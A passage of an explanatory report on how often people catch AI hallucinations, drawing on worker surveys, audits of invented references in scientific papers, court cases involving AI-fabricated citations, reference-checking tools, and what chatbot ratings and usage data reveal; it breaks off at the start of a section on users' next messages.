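### Surveys of workers

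Surveys of how many workers check AI output seem to disagree widely. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The paper also cites an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked the output, with 27% doing so in Germany. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 employed adults in the United States rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. That survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé-writing tool and stood to gain from a striking headline.

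| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy |
| EY | Fewer than 33% checked regularly |
| Resume Now | 35% reviewed the output rarely or only occasionally |
| Kelley and colleagues | 75% checked at least sometimes |

Differences in the questions may explain most of the disagreement. Someone who checks one answer in five could truthfully be in the 66%, the 35% and the 75%, but would probably not say they check regularly. None of the surveys asked what share of outputs people check, which is needed to estimate how many errors they could catch.

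More than half of the employees in the KPMG and Melbourne study also said they had made mistakes at work by relying on AI too much. This suggests that users eventually notice many errors they first missed, but the figure includes only people who noticed their mistakes.

### Why surveys can't give a detection rate

The German-language survey in *Calibrated Trust* comes closest to measuring detection. Of the 187 chatbot users surveyed from December 2024 to January 2025, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination. That is the share who had noticed at least one error, so it depends on how many errors they received as well as how good they were at noticing them.

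Suppose that everyone received the same number of wrong answers, n, and noticed each one with the same probability, q. The chance of missing all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the share of people who noticed at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 68% and solving for q gives very different detection rates:

| Wrong answers each person received | Detection rate that would produce the 68% |
|---|---|
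| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 1% |

Most of these people used a chatbot daily or weekly, so they had probably received more than one or two wrong answers, but nobody counted them. A larger or more representative sample would make the 68% estimate more precise but would still leave q unknown.

How people said they recognised hallucinations also suggests that many went unnoticed. Of those who had encountered one, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Like the students who looked for something odd, they mostly described visible failures.

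Noticing an error often didn't change how much people trusted the system. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents said it was unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the large losses seem to have happened during the survey, when respondents who hadn't known about hallucinations saw an example. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and explained that they had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts. They now had reason to doubt those summaries but didn't know how many were wrong.

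The same formula makes changes over time hard to interpret. If 80% of respondents in next year's survey say they have encountered a hallucination, chatbots may have made more errors, people may have used them more, or users may have become better at noticing errors.

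## Audits of invented references in research papers

Nobody counted the wrong answers that people in those surveys received, but researchers can count the invented references in scientific papers. Public databases list most real papers, so an auditor can check whether a cited paper exists without understanding the research, whereas judging a claim in the text often takes an expert. An invented reference in a journal article also shows that several people missed it or let it stand, because the author, an editor and some reviewers saw the manuscript before publication.

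### References that match nothing

One of the two largest audits covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took them from three sites for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). They added a 10% sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, mostly biomedical. They then searched for each cited title in three rounds:

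1. They looked for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They had a language model remove references to things other than academic works and extract the title again where software had garbled it. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

Some of the references that still matched nothing were real, because no database is complete and some titles were still garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't try to decide which ones were invented. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treated that earlier level as ordinary error and anything above it as invention:

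estimated share invented = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 1.0% of references matched no known publication in 2021 and 1.4% matched none in 2025, the estimated share of invented references in 2025 is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The comparison gives an estimated total without identifying which of the 14,000 unmatched references per million were invented.

| Source | Share of references estimated to be invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
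|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references for the whole year by assuming that the trends continued until December. This estimate is less exact than it looks, because nearly two thirds of the total through August comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only one paper in ten.

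The method would also count any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match. Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that language models are the main cause. On arXiv, invented references were more common in subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual manuscripts with more of those signs.

Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A reader who looks up two or three references in a paper with only a few unmatched ones will probably find that they are all real.

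### Moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators, with help from screening software, decide which manuscripts to post. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. The other 21.2% isn't a detection rate, because arXiv doesn't systematically audit reference lists and moderators may have rejected those manuscripts for other faults. The share that they noticed is probably smaller.

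To test whether journals catch invented references, the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints. Authors may have cut some of the others during revision without anyone noticing that they were invented. However, the comparison leaves out rejected papers, so it would miss any that an editor turned down because of an invented reference.

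The rate of invented references differed only modestly with a journal's impact. Among the PubMed Central papers, invented references were most common in the lowest tenth of journals by impact and least common in the highest tenth. In the groups between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### The author's own check

Authors see a model's references before anyone else does, and nobody records the ones they delete. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. By comparison, about 0.4% of all references on arXiv are invented. The difference between these rates doesn't show how well authors check, because most references on arXiv may never have come from a model.

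The share of invented references in published papers is not enough to work out how often authors catch them. Suppose models invent 40% of the references they supply. If authors take 1% of their references from a model and check none of them, 0.4% of all their references will be invented. If they take 10% from a model and catch 90% of the invented ones, the result is also 0.4%.

Zhao and colleagues examined which authors were more likely to let invented references through by comparing papers with unmatched references to papers from the same field and time. In the papers with unmatched references, the last author, in many fields the senior member of the team, had published less before 2023: 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of unmatched references than large teams.

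This fits the idea that experts catch more errors, since someone who knows the literature is more likely to question a paper they have never heard of. But less experienced researchers may also take more references from language models and so receive more invented ones. Zhao and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't separate them. By 2025, these authors had also increased their output 1.3 to 3.1 times as much as the comparison group, which may have left them less time to check each paper.

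Familiar names may make invented references harder to doubt. When an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had published 69% more papers, on average, than researchers named in comparable real references.

### Two counts of the medical literature

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, they scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one:

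| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Readers may have noticed some of the fabrications without reporting them, or reported them without result, so this figure measures correction more than detection.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, describe how Topaz's team judged references one by one. Software looked up each publication's record by its DOI or PubMed number and compared it with the reference. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it didn't match the record and its title was missing from the major databases. They screened the results with a language model and checked some by hand.

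Both audits found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, but their counts differ enormously. For August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier, out of 125.6 million, and a model may invent a reference without one. According to *Practical Neurology*, the team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The team's count in the *Lancet* is therefore probably much too low. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if something other than invention had made references harder to match since 2022.

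### Conference reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers within a few weeks. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited all 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers because the references' titles matched nothing in the databases it searched. The researchers then looked up the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%).

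These figures may explain why reviewers rarely find invented references. A typical paper at these conferences has about 40 references. At the 2025 rate, a reviewer who looked up every reference would have to check roughly 1,600, across 39 papers, to find one affected paper. Reviewers also gain almost nothing from such a search, whereas a lawyer can win a case by showing that the other side's precedents don't exist.

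Reviewers may filter out some papers with invented references. Of the public manuscripts under review for ACL 2025, 30% had at least one flagged reference, compared with 18% of the papers at the conference. But most flagged references are real, only about a sixth of authors had made their manuscripts public, and reviewers may have rejected weak papers for other reasons.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS, a major AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted them by type. Sixty-six were complete inventions, and 27 mixed real and false details. Four of the other seven had a real arXiv number that led to a different paper, so a reader who clicked the link and saw a real paper might have assumed that the reference was correct.

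Two of the 100, however, were visible failures. One gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname" and included a note that the web address was still to come. Three to five reviewers read each paper, and the conference had told them to flag hallucinations, according to a NeurIPS statement in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). If they overlooked "Firstname Lastname", they probably hadn't read the reference list. Authors can also change their references after review, so reviewers may never have seen some of the 100.

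In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that roughly one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are likely to be invented. GPTZero found at least one in only about 1% of papers from the same conference. Russinovich and colleagues also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and they rely on software and web searches, while GPTZero had people confirm each case. They found likely inventions even in award-winning papers.

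Some conferences have added checks for invented references. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI conference ICLR hired GPTZero to check submissions after its reviewers missed invented references. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers before publication and found references to non-existent work in more than 100 of them.

### False alarms and older mistakes

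The most serious objection to these audits is that a reference can match nothing because the software failed. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17% were "phantoms". İlter's own breakdown shows that 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases, and some of those may be real works that the databases don't list. İlter has since renamed the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

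People also made mistakes in references long before ChatGPT, such as leaving out co-authors or giving the wrong year or conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) shows how much of what looks like invention has another cause. In 828 of 113,588 references from computing education papers published between 2021 and April 2026, the cited authors seemed to differ from the publisher's record. When the researchers checked these by hand, the most common explanation (229 cases) was that the paper was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variations.

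For its main count, one audit of computing education papers searched for 464 suspicious references, and a second person checked those that the first couldn't find. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, contained provably false details. All 30 came from 2025 or 2026, although the search went back to 2021, so older habits of careless citation don't explain them. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

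Each audit deals with false alarms in its own way:

| Audit | How it separates invented references from other errors |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Subtracts the share of unmatched references from before language models |
| Topaz and colleagues | Requires both the identifier and the title to fail |
| Sakai and colleagues | People look up the suspicious references |
| Denny and colleagues | Two people search, and at least one detail must be provably false |
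| Russinovich and colleagues | Ignores wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names |

These safeguards make the audits miss some inventions. Zhao and colleagues match only titles, so they usually count a reference with a real title and wrong authors as correct. They expect few such cases, but 17 of the 30 inventions in computing education were like this. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a real paper but credited it to three well-known researchers who hadn't written it. Denny and colleagues' method was especially likely to find such cases, because half of their candidates came from a search for wrong authors.

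The databases now contain invented references. Sakai and colleagues found one with its own entry in Google Scholar, so an author who looked it up would have found apparent confirmation that it existed. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference could pass their check once enough authors had copied it.

An author can cite an invented paper without having used a language model. Topaz's team couldn't determine what caused the fabrications, and mentioned paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possibilities. The cause matters for deciding whom to blame but not for measuring detection, because in each case the author cited a work without reading it and nobody removed the reference before publication.

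NeurIPS argues in its statement that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the research, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That is fair, but the false reference is still a hidden failure that the author and the reviewers missed.

### Software that checks references

Software can look up references far faster than reviewers can. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan with their tool, RefChecker, at about four cents per paper. Badalova and Mayr tested it and four other tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand, of which 33 were faulty:

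| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 1.4 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | −0.1 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 0.7 |

The best tools caught nearly all the faulty references but also flagged about half of the genuine ones. HalRef did no better than guessing, perhaps because its developer built it for papers in the ACL's format. The test used references from only three documents, and some of the faulty ones cited real work but got details wrong.

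False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where invented references are much rarer than in the test. If 40 of 10,000 references are invented, as on arXiv, RefChecker at its test rates would flag about 39 of them, along with about 5,000 genuine ones. Only about one flag in 130 would be correct, and editors who kept finding nothing wrong might stop checking the flags.

Counting the flagged references in each paper helps, because the software seldom flags several references in the same paper by mistake. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, only 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of the papers with four or more. But a conference that investigated only papers with four or more flagged references would have found 59 of the 295 papers with invented references, because most of the 295 had just one or two.

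### Real references that don't support the claim

A reference can also mislead when the cited paper exists but doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than invention and harder to detect. A reader can expose an invented reference just by searching for its title, but to check whether a real paper supports a claim, the reader has to obtain the paper, find the relevant passage, understand it and decide whether the claim goes too far. Two experts may disagree about that decision, and no database lists which claims a paper supports.

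Checking that a reference exists can therefore give false reassurance. All five tools in the comparison would pass an accurate reference to a real paper on the wrong subject. Even reading the source may not help, as the doctors in the skin disease study showed.

An audit of references that don't support the claims they are cited for would also need a baseline, because researchers made this error before ChatGPT. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found authors in computing education misreporting the conclusions of papers they cited. To apply the excess-over-baseline method, researchers would have to check large numbers of claims from before and after 2022 against their sources, and methods that could do this reliably are still under development.

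## Court filings and public reports: who finds the invented material

People have more reason to check a reference in court than in peer review. The opposing lawyer's job is to find weaknesses in a brief, and a judge has to decide whether the cases it cites support the argument. Courts also publish decisions, so some errors that users missed become public, occasionally with an account of who caught them.

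### What the database of court cases counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court decisions that involve AI-invented material. His public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had reached 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him that November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The list includes a case when a court has found or implied that someone relied on such material, usually citations. An invented citation therefore appears on the list only if somebody noticed it, the court wrote more than a passing remark about it, and Charlotin found the decision.

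Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) puts the number in the United States at about 955 among roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, or 2.4 in every 100,000. This rate covers only documented errors, and many of the 40 million cases probably never involved a written legal argument. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands more may be going unnoticed.

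The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give some reason to doubt this explanation. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write the same 92 legal documents and looked up every case cited. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or mismatched. The share dropped to 1.23% for a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Models released since then may do better.

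Fewer reported incidents could also mean that people are catching a smaller share. Early models mostly cited famous cases, while later ones cite more obscure cases, and more of them per document. A reader who has never heard of a case has less reason to be surprised by it. Some of the fall may be temporary, since Charlotin keeps adding older decisions as he finds them.

Most of the American cases involved people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices in them, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small firms have fewer colleagues to read a draft, but Pfefferkorn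 had no figures on how many filings small firms make, so her results don't show that they miss more errors than large firms.

Courts often can't tell whether AI caused an error. For 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, people suspected AI of errors that humans had made. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a 2009 case, and their software found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs lawyers filed before 2022.

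### Errors the other side missed

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), a leasing agent appealed after losing a lawsuit over unpaid wages and commissions. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, of which 21 were fabricated. For example, it attributed a passage about repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to a decision that never mentions summary judgment. The lawyer had used AI to help write the brief and had not read the cases.

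Most of the cited cases exist, so someone had to open them and look for the quoted words to find most of the errors. The owners' lawyers answered the appeal without noticing the errors, and won. They could apparently show that the argument was wrong without reading the cases it cited, so checking the quotations would have gained them little.

The court fined the agent's lawyer $10,000. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that the court denied the owners' lawyers' request for fees because they had not alerted it to the fabrications. They seemed to have learned of the problem only when the court demanded an explanation from the other side.

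In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer's fee dispute with a Mississippi city over his work in an earlier case, both sides cited invented cases. eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers on Both Sides of a Case Cite Fake Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that on each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI for research and drafting, and a local lawyer approved the filings without checking the citations. So each invented case got past the lawyer who drafted the document, the colleague who approved it and the opponents who received it. Judge Sharion Aycock noticed the problem while reviewing both sides' papers and raised it on her own initiative in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). In June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from her district's courts for two years.

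Some courts have begun to criticise lawyers who overlook invented material in an opponent's filings. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (2026) describes a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which the court complained that it "should not be left as the last line of defense". One member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee told the journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations only when something seemed off.

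### Invented cases in a judge's order

A dispute over a Labrador named Kyra shows how far an invented case can travel. Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* and the ABA Journal together give this account:

1. A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article about pet custody that cited a 1984 case, *Marriage of Twigg*, which does not exist.
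2. Munoz passed the article to her lawyer. The lawyer cited *Twigg* in a letter refusing the request, along with a second case that had the wrong date and concerned something else.
3. Torres Campos's lawyer replied to the letter without challenging either case.
4. The family court ruled for Munoz. Torres Campos's lawyer drafted the order that recorded his defeat and included both citations, and the judge signed it.
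5. Torres Campos appealed, and his side now said that the cases were invented.
6. Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was real, supplied three more false citations for it, and mocked the other side for failing to find it.

The appeals court fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000. It agreed that the family court was wrong to rely on the cases but held that Torres Campos had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order without checking them.

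Munoz's lawyer conceded that the later citations "may have" come from AI tools, but the original one came from a web page. When she first cited *Twigg*, she was therefore a downstream third party, as were the opposing lawyer and the judge. Each of them received the case from someone who seemed to vouch for it. After the judge signed the order, a court document also made the case look real, much as a Google Scholar entry can for an invented paper. Publishers of legal databases have had to decide how to display invented cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

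Sometimes the errors come from the judge's office. In a dispute over Mississippi's limits on teaching about diversity, a federal judge issued a temporary order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI and called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court gave the case to another judge in October 2026. An Oklahoma judge also admitted that an order he had drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two cases that do not exist.

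### Who noticed first

Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error, and its case summaries rarely include this information. In 30 consecutive entries for decisions dated between 22 March and 30 October 2024, the summary identifies the opponent as the finder in three, the judge in one, and no one in 26. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include errors that opposing lawyers reported and errors that courts discovered, but she doesn't separate them.

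Adding ten cases from court opinions and legal news gives 14 in which the finder is reasonably clear:

| Who noticed first | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing lawyer, or another lawyer in the case | 7 | *N.E.W. Credit Union v. Mehlhorn*, *Dukuray v. Experian*, *Anonymous v. NYC Department of Education*, *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, *In re Prince Global Holdings*, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York foreclosure appeal |
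| The court | 6 | *Noland*, *Withers*, *Nuvola v. Wright*, *Dec v. Mullin*, *Nitzan v. Adar BaEmakim*, a case before a New York magistrate judge |
| The person who filed it | 1 | *People v. Crabill* |

The tally is only illustrative. *Nuvola* and *Dec* are listed under the court by inference, because the court complained that the opponent had caught nothing. Four of the six cases in the court's row drew attention partly because the opposing lawyers had missed the errors, so opponents would probably account for a larger share of the discoveries in a random sample.

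Someone other than the filer noticed first in 13 of the 14 cases, but the way cases reach the record makes this almost inevitable. A lawyer who finds an invented case before filing deletes it, and no court writes about it. In *Crabill*, the lawyer found the problem before a hearing, and the case became public because the lawyer said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern.

Whoever finds invented material often doesn't catch all of it at once. In the New York appeal, NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer detected six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The other side called them formatting errors and filed more, for a total of 23. In *Mehlhorn*, after the opponent pointed out invented cases, the self-represented litigant cited eight new cases, four of which the court couldn't find. Both filers knew that someone was checking, so carelessness alone doesn't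 easily explain the second batch. They may have gone back to the same tool for replacements, as users did when they asked a chatbot to check its own answer.

### Sanctions and silence

Penalties vary widely. By Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers include a professional sanction, and 158 include a payment, with a median of $3,000. The largest total was about $110,000, in a dispute over an Oregon winery. The judge also dismissed the $29 million lawsuit after the plaintiff's lawyers filed 15 invented citations and eight misquotations without fully admitting what they had done.

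Courts tend to punish concealment more than the error itself. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

Even so, a lawyer who discovers an error after filing may be tempted to keep quiet. Suppose admitting it costs $1,000, and concealing it costs $10,000 if someone else finds it. Silence then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Professional duties and concern for their reputation should still lead many lawyers to report errors, but harsher penalties for concealment work best where someone else is likely to check.

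Courts are also beginning to reward people who report errors. In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case, a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations despite warnings, and the judge entered a default judgment against his client. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors. Together with the refusal in *Noland*, the award gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations even when they expect to win.

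### Reports and newspapers

In the best-known cases outside the courts, readers who had no part in writing the text found the invented material. Deloitte, a consulting firm, agreed to refund part of its fee for a $440,000 report to the Australian government (Willison, 2025). The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had alerted the media to the report's invented references. He had become suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed wrong for her.

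In May 2025 the news site NOTUS looked up the references in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health and found seven that didn't appear to exist. An epidemiologist told NOTUS that she had not written a paper listed under her name. The White House blamed formatting problems, so the role of AI is less certain than in the Deloitte case.

The same month, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, only five of which were real. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list, and a syndication company had supplied it to the newspaper. Readers noticed that it credited well-known novelists with books that nobody could find. The writer, the syndication company and the newspaper had not checked the titles.

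A well-known name can make an invented reference more believable to most readers, but the person named and their colleagues can recognise the error immediately. A widely read document is more likely to reach one of them than a consultant's report that only the client sees, so the same errors in the consultant's report may never be recognised.

### What makes a good finder

Someone is more likely to find invented material if they have a reason to look, a way to look it up, and no interest in the text being right. Few of the people who handle a court filing have all three:

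| Possible finder | Reason to look | Means to look up | Interest in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who filed it | Fear of sanctions, but little suspicion | Usually good | Wants it to be right |
| Self-represented litigant | Often unaware that AI invents cases | Often poor | Wants it to be right |
| Opposing lawyer | Strong, unless already winning | Usually good | Wants it to be wrong |
| Judge or law clerk | Has to rule on the argument | Good, but short of time | None, unless the court drafted it |
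| Outside reader | Varies | Depends on what the reader knows | None |

Trust in a tool can give users less reason to check its output. Lawyers have also filed errors after using research products made for their profession. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how models handle missing legal sources, cites a test in which such products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed theirs as free of hallucinations.

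The ability to look up a case depends partly on money. Liu and colleagues write that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per query, and free collections of American cases are incomplete. In Canada, a single free database covers nearly all recent decisions, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that make these checks easier.

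Courts also have little time to check citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge who said that her court, one of the country's busiest, had "scant resources to spare" for finding false ones.

Software could take over some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and tested whether AI agents that could search legal databases would find them. The agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. Several models found most of the nonexistent cases, but none could reliably detect wrong page numbers, partly because the free databases often lack page numbers.

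Limited access also causes false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that the free database did not list. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 66% of them invented, compared with 25% for GPT-5, which more often checked other sources first. A self-represented litigant who uses only the free database could make the same mistake and delete a genuine citation.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

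If two people search the same filings independently, the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some of them and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The formula is:

estimated total = (finds of A × finds of B) / finds they share

Suppose that opposing lawyers find 60 invented citations and judges find 40, and that 24 are on both lists. The judges found 24 of the lawyers' 60, or 40%. If the judges are equally good at finding the citations that the lawyers missed, the 40 they found are also 40% of the total, so the total is 100. Together the two groups found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, so nobody found the other 24.

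Courts don't produce the separate lists that this method requires. When an opponent reports an invented case, the judge looks it up and confirms it, as in *Anonymous v. NYC Department of Education*. If the judges in the example learned of all 60 errors the lawyers found and added them to the 16 that only the judges had found, their list would have 76 errors. All 60 would be on both lists, so the formula would give 60 × 76 / 60 = 76. That is the number already known, so the estimate would wrongly put the number of errors that both groups missed at zero. If the records instead credited each error only to the first person who reported it, the lists would not overlap and the formula would require dividing by zero.

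Even two people who never spoke to each other would tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose that 100 citations name cases that don't exist and another 100 misrepresent real cases. Each person finds 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second:

| | Nonexistent cases | Misrepresented cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the filings | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by B | 80 | 10 | 90 |
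| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125, when the true total is 200. Applied to each kind of error separately, it gives the correct totals of 100 and 100.

A court system could run this test by having two law clerks check the same random sample of filings without seeing each other's notes, and then estimating each kind of error separately. The result would also cover cases that no opponent had challenged, because the sample is random. It would still leave out errors that neither clerk could recognise, such as a subtle misreading of a real case.

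## What ratings and usage data show developers

A company with millions of users can't check every answer its chatbot gives, so it relies heavily on telemetry, such as ratings, acceptances, edits and return visits. Most of these signals come from what users do after they receive an answer, which depends on whether they believe it rather than whether it is true.

| Signal | User missed the error | User caught the error |
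|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Usually nothing, sometimes a thumbs up | Usually nothing, sometimes a thumbs down |
| Next message | A new request, or thanks | A correction, a rephrased request, or no message |
| Acceptance of suggested code | Accepted | Rejected, if the user caught the error in time |
| Edits | The user keeps the code | The user changes or deletes the code |
| Repeat use | The user returns as before | The user may return less often |
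| Completed tasks | Completed | Often still completed |
| Support tickets | No ticket | Sometimes a ticket |

When a user misses an error, four of the seven signals record a success, and the other three record either nothing or praise.

### Ratings

Most users don't rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), which came from about 2% of their conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate an answer.

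How often users leave ratings varies between products. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 19% of conversations with a Meta research chatbot contained at least one rating. People who try out a research chatbot may be more interested in judging it than developers who are trying to finish their work.

Users can only mark down problems they notice. Most of the thumbs-down ratings in the Meta data were for nonsensical or off-topic answers, which people can usually recognise without checking anything. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60,000 rated ChatGPT messages and found that 86% of the ratings were thumbs up. The sample included only people who sent another message after the rated answer, so it left out anyone who clicked thumbs down and gave up.

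### The user's next message

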